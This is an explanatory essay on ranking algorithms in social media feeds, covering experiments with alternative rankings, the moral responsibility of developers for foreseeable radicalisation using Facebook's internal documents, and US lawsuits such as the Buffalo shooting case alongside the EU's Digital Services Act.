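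Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The researchers measured agreement by repeatedly drawing groups of 100 participants and comparing how far opinions within them had converged. Bridging produced more agreement than personalised engagement ranking in 65% of comparisons, but more than random selection in only 35%. This version of bridging may explain the weak result, because it favours an even split of upvotes between the two sides, however few upvotes there are. An argument with 20 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 150 from liberals and 120 from conservatives.

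The other three topics were predictions researchers could later check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. In 67% of comparisons, intelligence-based ranking made groups' average predictions more accurate than random selection did. But ranking by total votes beat it 83% of the time, even though participants found those posts the least civil and the most emotional. With only three predictions, a ranking could do well just because its arguments happened to favour the right answers.

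Participants rated the posts chosen by personalised engagement ranking as the most insightful, but this ranking led to the least agreement and the least accurate predictions. This is a problem for survey-based ranking, because a platform that asked users which feed was most insightful would have kept the one that misled them most. Ranking by survey responses has also had little testing. Milli and colleagues did not test whether a feed ranked by stated preference would change users' attitudes over time.

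### Whose values?

Each of these methods requires someone to decide what a feed should promote. Piccardi and colleagues' list of hostile features includes opposition to bipartisan cooperation, but a voter can have principled reasons to reject a compromise. Challenging Stereotypes filtered out strongly partisan, very pessimistic and "frivolous" posts when choosing which to add. Posts campaigning for a cause that one party dislikes could easily fail those filters, and they would also rank low under bridging. Burton and colleagues add that agreement isn't always desirable. When predicting sea-level rise, a group with varied opinions may get closer to the truth than one that has converged on the wrong answer.

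Defenders reply that engagement ranking also promotes some values over others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in the X feeds they studied, while concern for others was much weaker. This is a good answer to anyone who treats engagement as neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular replacement. A company that chose to rank for compassion would still be choosing for people who had not agreed to it. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. That aim is reasonable, but it still relies on their judgement of which conflicts are constructive.

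Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts because of possible concerns about censorship. But lowering a post in the feed can have much the same effect as removing it. Half of the participants saw no more than 94 posts a day, so many would never have reached a post that had dropped 150 places.

Participants had also agreed to have their feeds altered, yet 74% said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. If a platform made the same change without telling anyone, the change's influence would be as hidden as that of engagement ranking. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's concern about covert influence could then apply here too, however good the platform's aim.

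Letting users choose a ranking answers much of this objection. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that the X team has released its code so others can build their own rankings. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building similar feeds for Bluesky. But people who enjoy hostile posts are unlikely to choose a feed that hides them, and many others keep the default, as most participants in the 2023 experiment on X had done. Even where the law requires platforms to offer an alternative, they usually decide which feed people see first.

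## Whether developers are morally responsible for radicalisation they could foresee

A company that chooses which feed most people see may be morally responsible for its effects on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers hold people responsible for a harm only if they helped to cause it, could have known it might happen, and were free to act differently. A product maker's responsibility also depends on whether it had a reasonable alternative, because almost any product with a billion users will harm some of them.

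Suppose Nadia leads the team that builds a video platform's ranking system. She wants people to watch longer and has no sympathy for extremists. One viewer kills a stranger after months of being recommended videos that describe immigrants as invaders.

### Contributing to the harm

Nadia shares responsibility for the killing only if her system contributed to it, which is usually the hardest condition to establish. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) concluded that studies had been too weakly designed to provide good evidence about the role of recommenders. The better YouTube audits that followed mostly found that recommendations seldom drew new viewers to extremist content.

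A developer can be responsible for radicalisation even if her system is not the main cause, although companies often reply as if critics had said it was. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. That autumn a memo to staff, Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, denied that social media was "the primary cause of polarization". It pointed out that American polarisation began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. Haugen (2021), in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*, made a weaker claim, that Facebook might not have caused all these problems but had "definitely made them worse". The memo's evidence is compatible with this claim, though Haugen did not estimate how much worse Facebook had made them.

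A developer can also do wrong without causing an attack. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, defines complicity as wrongly and foreseeably risking a contribution to someone else's wrong. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, even though nobody died. A developer who carelessly raises the risk of violence is in much the same position if nobody can connect an attack to her system. The evidence on recommenders better supports accusing a developer of creating such a risk than blaming her for a particular death.

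Howard argues that amplification makes complicity worse, and compares it to selling a terrorist a larger gun. A ranking system can make a post that incites violence more dangerous by showing it to more people. It can also fill a few people's feeds with such posts, which leaves less room for posts that argue against them.

### What Facebook's staff reported

The best public evidence of what a company knew comes from Facebook. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. She had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook. She reported that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly the features that suggested groups to join.

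The figure probably counts people who joined after clicking on a suggestion, some of whom would have found the group anyway. Horwitz and Seetharaman give no comparable figure for, say, gardening groups, so Facebook's tools may not have favoured extremist groups. People can also join a group without adopting its views. The finding is therefore only modest evidence that Facebook radicalised people, but it is strong evidence that the company had reason to worry, and one of its researchers had concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem".

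Facebook executives were warned in a 2018 slide that, if left unchecked, the platform would show users "more and more divisive content" to hold their attention. In January of that year, Facebook had introduced its "meaningful social interactions" change, which used a points system that gave a like one point and a comment 15 or 30. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that data scientists soon warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. One Polish party estimated that the change had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

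In 2019 a Facebook researcher created an account for an invented conservative woman, Carol Smith, and engaged only with what Facebook recommended. Within days the recommendations led to QAnon, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*. Facebook dismissed this as "a study of a hypothetical user", The Markup reported, and said it had since stopped recommending political groups. It told CBS News that the research had helped it decide to ban QAnon.

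Like the bots in other audits, Carol accepted every recommendation, so her experience doesn't show how many real people followed the same path. But Facebook could foresee that some would without knowing how many. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that any algorithm risks promoting content harmful to some users.

These documents come from a whistleblower and from journalists looking for failures, and in a company that large, somebody has probably warned about almost everything. The timing of the warnings matters more. James Barnes, a former employee, said that Facebook had hoped the 2018 change would bring people together and did not understand how it might backfire. If he is right, Facebook is less to blame for introducing the new ranking than for keeping parts of it after its own staff had described the effects.

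### When ignorance is an excuse

Nadia may have had no such warnings. Rudy explains in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that ignorance usually excuses people unless they are to blame for it. In *Ethics of ignorance*, Wieland (2020) describes two opposing views of when they are. Volitionists blame people only if they realised they ought to find out more, while attributionists blame them whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

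If Nadia never thought about extremism because she cared only about viewing time, volitionists would excuse her and attributionists would not. The volitionist view seems too generous, because it would excuse developers who cared so little about the people their system affects that the question never occurred to them. Rudy also rejects it, because he thinks it relies on too narrow an idea of what people can control.

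What a developer should know also depends on what the profession has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a self-copying program, and lost control when it spread much faster than expected. Nobody would accept being surprised by the spread as an excuse now that worms are familiar. Similarly, an engineer who optimised for watch time in 2012 has a better excuse than one who does so after years of public argument about extremist recommendations.

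Mbioh's *Beyond Echo Chambers and Rabbit Holes* describes a process that would be harder to foresee. He argues that recommenders constantly experiment, and that a person can radicalise through many small shifts even if no single video is clearly harmful. He illustrates this "algorithmic drift" with an imagined scenario, so it is a possibility rather than a finding. If it happens, Nadia could check every video and notice nothing wrong. She could foresee the harm only by studying how people change over months, so her blame would depend on whether she should have commissioned such research.

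### Foreseeing that someone will be harmed

Nadia can't predict which viewer will attack someone. In the earlier invented example, recommendations raised the expected number of attackers among a million viewers from one a year to three. The extra risk from any one viewer is two in a million a year, so she would be right to expect that no particular viewer will attack anyone. But the chance that her recommendations cause at least one extra attack is about 86% in a year and more than 99.99% over five years.

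A developer can be responsible for an attack without having been able to foresee which user would commit it. Otherwise, companies with millions of customers could almost never be responsible for rare harms. A dairy that knows two of its million bottles contain deadly bacteria can't excuse itself by saying that it doesn't know who will drink them.

However, a company is not to blame just because it can predict that a few of its many users will do harm. Howard gives the example of a taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub, where the passenger kills someone in a fight. The driver is not an accomplice, because he had no reason to expect it. A company that provides a billion rides can be fairly sure that a few will end in violence, yet it does nothing wrong by taking people to nightclubs. The rides are useful, they don't make passengers more violent, and the company has no reasonable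 way to identify the few who will kill.

Foresight of this kind instead creates a duty to take reasonable precautions. In one of Howard's examples, the owners of a parking garage should install lights, but they can't be expected to prevent every crime. Requiring that would force them to close, which would also hurt drivers who need somewhere to park. In the other, a gun manufacturer should do what it reasonably can to keep its products out of crimes, for instance by making bullets traceable.

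*Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) compares Facebook to tobacco, opioids and cars before seat belts. Cars are the closest match, because they are very useful, predictably kill some people and can be made safer without being abolished. They also kill pedestrians who never chose to drive, just as radicalised users can kill people who have never opened the app. But engineers can use crash tests to measure how much a seat belt reduces injuries, and nobody has measured how many attacks a change in ranking would prevent. That uncertainty makes it harder to say which precautions developers must take, though cheap ones may be worth taking anyway.

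### Control and alternatives

*The Users Aren't Alright* (2022), a paper on dangerous recommendations to people with mental illness, asks who is accountable for recommendations that nobody would intend to make. Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" here, arguing that the less direct control people have over a complex machine, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for what it does.

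Developers don't choose individual recommendations, but they help choose what the system rewards, and they can change it when they see the results. In 2018, Facebook gave an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like. Its staff later found that these reactions were especially common on toxic and false posts. According to CBS News, Facebook cut the weight to 1.5 in early 2020 and to zero that September. The company therefore had enough control over what its feed tended to promote to be responsible for it, even if it could not predict who would see each post.

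Facebook also had alternatives. In 2017 a team led by Carlos Gomez Uribe proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the reach of posts that hyperactive users favoured. These users were much more partisan than average, and their activity gave them extra influence over the ranking. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, worried that the change would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. Mark Zuckerberg approved it but cut its strength by 80%, according to Horwitz and Seetharaman.

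Facebook also boosted posts that long chains of people were likely to share. It removed this boost for health and civic information in spring 2020, after early tests found that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions Facebook was trying to increase.

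Some of these objections carry more weight than others. Unfairness to innocent publishers harms other people, and executives should consider it, while lower engagement mainly harms the company. Howard accepts that such burdens count, but thinks companies should bear more of them when the danger is incitement to murder and their own system is amplifying it. None of this proves that either proposal would have prevented anyone from radicalising.

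In *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020), Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, replied that the Wall Street Journal had picked out a few rejected ideas and ignored dozens of changes. He wrote that Facebook had restricted which groups it recommended, expanded fact-checking and assigned more than 35,000 people to safety and security, sometimes at the expense of revenue. This fairly answers the charge that Facebook did nothing, but his list begins with the 2018 ranking change, which Facebook's own researchers had already linked to angrier political posts.

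Facebook also relied on software to catch dangerous posts after they had spread. Haugen told the Senate that the company's research had found it could not adequately identify such content (CNN transcript, 2021). If she was right, removing dangerous posts was not a sufficient precaution, and Facebook had more reason to change what its ranking rewarded.

### The attacker's own choice

Nadia's strongest defence is that the viewer chose to kill. Millions of people can watch the same videos without hurting anyone. In its memo, Facebook took this position on the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, saying that responsibility "rests squarely with the perpetrators". It then added politicians and others who had actively encouraged them. Facebook accepted that people can share responsibility for violence that others freely commit, but denied that its own contribution made it responsible.

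Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, defends shared responsibility with an example in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead and tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. As Stringer expects, Omar freely decides to take revenge. Under a doctrine in Anglo-American criminal law, Omar's free act breaks the connection between Stringer and the killing. Blomberg argues that it doesn't break the moral connection, and that both men can be fully to blame.

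One person's responsibility for a harm does not reduce another's. If a nightclub's owner locks the fire exit and an arsonist then sets the building alight, the owner is still to blame for locking the exit, and the arsonist is no less guilty because of it. The legal philosopher John Gardner similarly argues in *Complicity and causality* that accomplices contribute causally to a wrong, but in a different way from the person who commits it.

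Nadia is much less culpable than Stringer, who intended a death and knew exactly whom he was provoking. Blomberg thinks that people can be responsible for someone else's wrong through recklessness or negligence, but that they are then not fully to blame. Nadia's connection to the killing is also more remote than the connection in Howard's main argument, which concerns a platform's complicity with the person who posts incitement. The killing depended on both the poster's decision and the viewer's.

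Another reply to Nadia's defence is that her system may have influenced the viewer's choice. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues that an algorithm may show someone far-right propaganda partly because this gets them to watch more than they would rationally choose to. According to the paper, this would make the algorithm manipulative whatever its engineers intended.

This reply has limits, because manipulating someone into watching another video does not amount to manipulating them into murder, and it is rarely possible to show that recommendations changed a particular attacker's mind. If the system had bypassed the attacker's judgement, he would also be less to blame, which few critics of platforms want to say. More plausibly, recommendations can influence people who remain free to refuse. In that case, the attacker is fully responsible for the killing, and Nadia may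 still share responsibility for it.

### Many hands

Nadia did not build the platform alone. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor investigation of earlier accidents. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person, because one person's mistake might not have been fatal without other people's mistakes.

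Many people contribute to a feed. Engineers build the models, managers set their targets, advertisers pay for the attention and users supply the posts. Party staff in Spain told Facebook that they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but that "you use what works". Even people who comment to complain about a post can help it spread.

These people don't share the blame equally, because it depends on what each of them knew and could have changed. An advertiser who buys space across millions of feeds usually knows little about the posts beside its ads and can change little by leaving on its own, though a boycott might have more effect. A user who posts one exaggerated insult may do nothing seriously wrong, but thousands of such posts together can make violence seem more acceptable. Howard argues that if users couldn't foresee this but the platform could, the platform is the only wrongdoer.

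At Facebook, every significant proposal to make ranking safer needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Staff called the process "Eat Your Veggies". A former marketing director said it stopped engineers from letting their own politics influence the platform, which is a reasonable aim. The process also let several departments block a change without any of them being accountable for the result.

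But when the departments disagreed, the decision went to Zuckerberg. The problem of many hands is therefore less serious here than with the Therac-25, because on some important proposals the reports identify who decided and what he had heard. The reports also identify people who tried to help. In an August 2020 resignation letter, one researcher complained that decision makers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" promising measures, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. Someone who finds a problem and proposes a remedy deserves much less blame than the person who rejects it.

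### Blame and the duty to look

Blaming individuals works best when someone knew of a serious risk and turned down a reasonable remedy. It works badly when one team understands the danger, another controls the ranking and a third sets the targets. Howard treats companies as agents with duties of their own, so a company can be at fault for failing to bring this knowledge together even if no employee had all of it. A company can also pay for repairs that no engineer could afford. But blaming only the company could protect the executives who made its decisions, and any penalty may fall on staff who objected to those decisions.

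Companies also have duties to prevent future harm, which don't depend on proof that they caused a past attack. Howard says platforms should assess the risks of their products, publish plans to reduce them and answer for the results. They should look for incitement themselves instead of waiting for complaints. He suggests that it may be enough to stop promoting posts that are harmful only in large numbers. Campbell (2026) argues that companies have a duty to remove misinformation, partly because platforms structure people's choices in harmful ways. But removing posts leaves that structure in place, so a duty to correct the ranking fits this problem better.

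Some object that such duties would make companies censors. Kaplan called attempts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", and the philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that large platforms are public forums that should allow nearly everything a state must allow. Howard replies that almost nobody thinks Facebook violates free speech by banning spam or pornography. Kramer's argument also applies less well to changes in ranking, because a right to post something doesn't include a right to have a company recommend it to strangers. Still, a company that demoted every opinion it considered extreme would have great power over public debate, which is a good reason to make it publish its rules.

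A duty to monitor also discourages companies from staying ignorant of their systems' effects, because it makes failing to investigate a fault in itself. The public knows so much about Facebook's failures largely because Facebook paid researchers to look for them. If companies were to blame only for what they knew, their safest policy would be to employ no such researchers, and Nadia's platform would benefit from never having investigated what its recommendations do.

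## What courts and regulators hold platforms to

A developer can share moral responsibility for an attack without being legally liable for it. In the United States, victims who sue a platform must overcome a federal immunity, the constitutional protection of speech, and the rule that defendants are liable only for harm closely enough connected to their conduct. Courts have dismissed several such cases before trial, including the lawsuits over the Buffalo shooting, which New York's highest court rejected in November 2026. The European Union relies more on duties that apply before anyone is hurt.

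### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of defamatory posts because it had screened and edited some offensive content. Prodigy would have been safer if it had moderated nothing. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. As *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (Appellate Division, Fourth Department, 2025) sets out the test, immunity depends on what a claim would hold the company liable for, not on what the plaintiffs call it. A service has no immunity for content it helped to create or develop. Recommendations are hard to classify under this test because the platform chooses who sees a video that someone else made.

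In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped the group reach supporters. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled that arranging and displaying other people's posts did not make Facebook their creator, even when it showed them to users who had not looked for them. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann, who disagreed in part, thought Facebook went beyond publishing when it suggested friends and groups, because it was then "proactively creating networks of people". On his view, Section 230 might not cover the group suggestions that a Facebook researcher had blamed for most extremist group joins.

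*M.P. v. Meta* (2025) concerned the murder of nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. M.P., a child of one victim, alleged that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised the gunman. The Fourth Circuit followed *Force* and compared ranking to a newspaper editor's decision about which articles to put on the front page. Judge Allison Rushing would have let the negligence claim continue, because she considered Facebook's recommendations of groups, people or events to be its own speech. According to the law professor Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, the majority replied that M.P. had never made that argument.

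The Third Circuit, by contrast, ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video. A child had died attempting the challenge after the video appeared in her For You feed. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, while Section 230 covers only other people's content. When the Appellate Division considered the Buffalo case in July 2025, it knew of no other appellate decision that took this view of recommendation algorithms.

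Some plaintiffs avoid the dispute about recommendations by suing over features the company built itself. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the danger didn't depend on what anyone's message said. It added that the plaintiffs could not have sued Snap for publishing other users' videos of speeding.

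### The First Amendment

The reasoning in *Anderson* helps plaintiffs with Section 230, but if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms moderate content. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts, but most justices agreed that a company expresses itself when it selects and organises other people's speech. They did not decide whether this also applies to feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", without applying any content standards.

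Real feeds rarely respond to behaviour alone, so an engagement-optimised feed may not be the kind the justices set aside. X, for example, also limits repeated posts by one author and filters out spam and graphic violence. Nobody knows how much a company's own standards have to contribute to its ranking before the ranking counts as speech. The answer could differ within one platform, since a rule against hate speech expresses a judgement about content more clearly than a weight on predicted replies does.

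### Whose act caused the harm

Plaintiffs who overcome both obstacles still have to show proximate cause, meaning that the platform's conduct was connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. Another person's deliberate crime usually breaks that connection unless the crime was foreseeable.

Courts have applied this rule strictly to mass shootings. After a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, victims and relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The Sixth Circuit found no direct connection between the companies and the gunman. The ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs seeking to hold social media liable for Pulse nightclub attack lose* reported the court's reasoning that, if viewing relevant content were enough, platforms would be "liable for seemingly endless acts of modern violence". The Fourth Circuit gave proximate cause as its second reason for rejecting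 M.P.'s claims, so M.P. would have lost even without Section 230. Meta (2025) emphasised this second ground when it asked the Supreme Court not to hear the case.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued platforms under a federal law against aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the platforms had not consciously taken part in the attack and that their algorithms matched Islamic State videos with interested users in the same way as any other content. That reasoning is a better defence against an accusation of deliberately helping terrorists than against a claim of defective design, because a maker's indifference to how people use a product can make it dangerous. In a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, the justices declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations,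 leaving the question to the lower courts.

### The design-defect theory in the Buffalo case

Survivors of the Buffalo attack and relatives of the victims tried to avoid all three obstacles by suing the platforms as designers of defective products. Under strict products liability, an injured person can win without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The plaintiffs accepted that the racist material the gunman saw was constitutionally protected and that the platforms could not be liable merely for publishing it.

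The plaintiffs alleged that the platforms exploited young users' psychological vulnerabilities to keep them engaged. According to the complaints, the gunman became addicted and isolated while recommendation algorithms kept showing him racist and violent content, and he was eventually radicalised. The plaintiffs also accused the companies of failing to warn users and parents about addiction.

They said the companies could have stopped playing videos automatically, stopped sending notifications at night, given each feed an end, let users limit their own time, checked ages, strengthened parental controls and made accounts easier to delete. Most of these changes would not require anyone to review posts.

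The complaints also covered 4chan, Discord, Twitch and Snap, which the plaintiffs accepted did not use content-recommendation algorithms. For these services, the plaintiffs relied on features such as badges, streaks and trophies. This made the alleged defect much broader than engagement-optimised ranking, and the plaintiffs had to explain how these features contributed to the massacre.

A trial judge, Paula Feroleto, allowed the lawsuits to proceed in March 2024.

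### The dismissal in July 2025

The Appellate Division reversed that decision by three votes to two. Justice Stephen Lindley, writing for the majority, concluded that the lawsuits were about content. The plaintiffs did not allege, and in his view could not plausibly have alleged, that the gunman would have murdered anyone if he had been addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. Section 230 therefore applied, regardless of how the plaintiffs labelled their claims.

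Lindley continued that a case based only on addiction would fail on causation, because nobody could reasonably conclude that addictive features alone had led to mass murder. Relying on the racist videos made the plaintiffs' claim more about publishing, but relying on notifications and scrolling instead weakened its connection to the attack.

The majority also thought that *Anderson* would not help the plaintiffs, because if recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them under *Moody*. Lindley called the combination a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour. He noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged that the algorithms relied solely on the gunman's behaviour, only that the companies chose material to maximise his engagement. This distinction is narrow, since companies predict engagement largely from behaviour, and by relying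 on it the majority gave an important constitutional argument too little scrutiny.

In his dissent, Justice Henry Nowak treated the addictive features as separate from the content. He argued that the companies could have met their alleged duty by adding age checks or removing notifications, without reviewing or taking down posts. He compared the case to *Lemmon* and a claim against the video-chat site Omegle for pairing children with adults. He considered *M.P.* different because the plaintiff there had blamed the extremist material itself.

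This is a good answer to the cat-video argument for notifications and parental controls. Harms often have several necessary causes, and the content can be one of them without being what the defendant did wrong. A company that wakes a teenager at 2 a.m. is responsible for waking him, whatever he then watches. It works less well for the ranking itself. To stop recommending racist videos, a platform has to identify them and show them less, which is hard to distinguish from an editor's work.

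Nowak also argued that platforms are products even though they are intangible. New York courts consider how much control a company has over a product's design, how standardised the product is, and whether the company is best placed to know its dangers. He thought social media met all these conditions. He called the platforms "uniform for all users", which describes the software better than the feed, since he also objected that algorithms push different content to different people. But personalisation arguably strengthens his point about knowledge, because only the company can see what it is showing everyone.

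If a claim did involve content, for example through autoplay or an endless feed, the dissenting judge would have treated the algorithm as helping to create or develop information, which would put the company outside Section 230's protection. The majority objected that the same reasoning would expose platforms to liability for every defamatory post they recommend.

### The Court of Appeals ruling

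New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took up the case in September 2026. Its *Case Issue Statements* (2026) listed whether platforms are products among the questions to be argued. On 23 November the court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, without settling most of these questions.

*NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes the unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion. The majority rejected the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the complaints never specified those services' addictive features, so the plaintiffs had not shown that their claims fell outside Section 230. It dismissed the claims against Meta, Google, Reddit and their subsidiaries because it found that the attack was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how these companies had designed their platforms, and that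 the gunman's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain".

Because the claims failed under New York's law of causation, the judges did not need to decide whether a federal statute also blocked them. They probably also ruled narrowly because they disagreed with each other. Goldman counts the vote as three to one to three, with Judge Caitlin Halligan in the middle. He speculates that Judge Jenny Rivera's long dissent was the majority opinion until Halligan changed sides. Nobody outside the court can confirm this, but dismissal needed Halligan's vote for a majority.

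Halligan conceded, in agreement with the dissenters, that the complaints adequately alleged that the companies had "tortiously designed addictive products". She had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health. She also questioned how far the state's Section 230 precedent, which protects "traditional editorial functions", applies to modern social media. Four of the seven judges therefore accepted the plaintiffs' account of the product, but this is not binding because it did not decide the case.

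She rejected the last step in the plaintiffs' argument, which linked harm to a user with a massacre. The gunman had planned the attack carefully and carried it out with extraordinary violence, and she knew of no court that had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. She also worried that liability based on a correlation between social media use and a harmful act would be extremely broad. The plaintiffs' argument also still depended partly on racist content, which they had acknowledged was a necessary link.

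Judge Rivera, who dissented in part, thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become so common that companies should have foreseen that defective platforms could trigger them (Reuters, *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026). She agreed with dismissing the claims against Twitch, Discord and 4chan, so the judges mainly disagreed about the companies that recommend content.

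Part of this disagreement depends on whether a company must foresee an attack by a particular user, or only that one of its many users will eventually commit one. Under Rivera's approach, a jury could decide that foreseeing an attack by some user was enough. The majority's word "extraordinary" could mean either that an event is rare for one person or that it is unlikely to happen at all.

Halligan's concern about correlation is harder to answer. Even if companies could foresee that some users would attack people, a jury would need evidence that the platforms' design contributed to this attack, and the gunman's diary alone can't establish that. Rivera could reply that the plaintiffs had not yet had the chance to obtain the companies' records. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it assumed the allegations were true and made no finding about what had radicalised the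 gunman.

In a footnote, the majority limited its conclusion to cases in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the attacker, not the plaintiffs directly. The ruling therefore does not rule out a lawsuit by an addicted user in New York.

The day after the ruling, a lawyer for one victim's family said they were assessing their legal options, according to WGAU. An appeal to the US Supreme Court would be difficult, because that court generally doesn't review decisions that rest on state law, as the ruling for Meta, Google and Reddit does. The plaintiffs could ask the Court of Appeals to reconsider, but such requests rarely succeed.

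### When the user is the injured person

Plaintiffs have done better when they claim that a platform harmed them directly. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded a woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the state of New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury reached a $375 million verdict against the company in March, and in August a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health.

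The Los Angeles case contrasts more closely with Buffalo. No third person's crime came between the platform and the injury, so the jury did not have to decide whether a murder was foreseeable. A plaintiff who lost sleep because of notifications can also describe the harm without mentioning what any post said. New Mexico's case differs in that the state sued on the public's behalf.

About 2,400 similar lawsuits are pending in federal court. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap argued that Section 230 protects them from claims that they failed to warn users about addictive design. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeal as premature, without ruling on Section 230, because federal appeals courts usually review a judge's decisions after the case has ended. The first trials in lawsuits brought by school districts are due to begin in February 2027.

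These verdicts could change ranking indirectly. A company that removes autoplay or limits late-night use to avoid paying injured teenagers would also reduce the time that other users spend with extremist recommendations. But the verdicts do not overcome the legal problem in the Buffalo case or show that recommendations radicalise people, and appeals courts could still overturn them.

Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) notes that technology companies have largely escaped federal regulation in the United States, but that court penalties can be just as severe. Lawsuits are a slow way to regulate ranking, however, because they begin after someone has been hurt and a jury's award doesn't specify which ranking weights to change.

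### Europe's duties before harm

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms manage risk, so a regulator can act without proving that a recommendation caused a particular attack. The strictest duties cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and took effect for the first of them in August 2023. The European Commission can fine these companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

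| Rule | What a platform must do | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Explain the main criteria behind its recommendations, and why some count more than others | Whether the explanation matches the system in use |
| Article 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks from its recommender | Whether the ranking actually contributes to a harm |
| Article 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks | Whether a change reduced the harm |
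| Article 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Effects that neither the company nor the auditor measured |
| Article 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not profile the user | Whether people can find it and want to keep using it |

Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish their ranking weights. A company might comply by explaining that it prioritises posts a user is likely to reply to, without revealing whether a reply counts ten times or 27 times as much as a like. It must also explain how users can change the criteria and, if it offers a choice of rankings, make that choice easy to reach from the feed.

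The systemic risks in Article 34 include the spread of illegal content and harm to public security, elections, fundamental rights, children and people's mental health. Radicalisation is not a separate category, but it can fall under these risks because terrorist content is illegal and violence threatens public security. The law sets no numerical limit on risk, so companies have considerable freedom to decide what to measure. A platform that studies only average users could overlook the few most likely to be affected.

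Article 38 doesn't require an unprofiled feed to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. Popularity reflects engagement, so a user who turns off profiling can still receive whatever provoked the most people. Such a feed protects users from recommendations based on their personal weaknesses, but it doesn't necessarily reduce anger or extremism.

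A regulator also has to check how a platform offers the choice, not just that the setting exists. Meta let people in the Netherlands select an unprofiled feed on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps switched back to the profiled one when users closed and reopened them. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep the user's choice until the user changed it. Meta said it would appeal.

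Platforms published the first independent audits in late 2024. Auditors must give a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion on each legal duty, and a company must explain how it will respond to any report that is not positive. Auditors can verify fairly directly that a platform has an explanation of its ranking, an unprofiled option and a written risk assessment. To verify that the platform's precautions work, they would need experiments comparing users with and without those precautions, so a positive opinion on compliance is not evidence that the ranking is safe.

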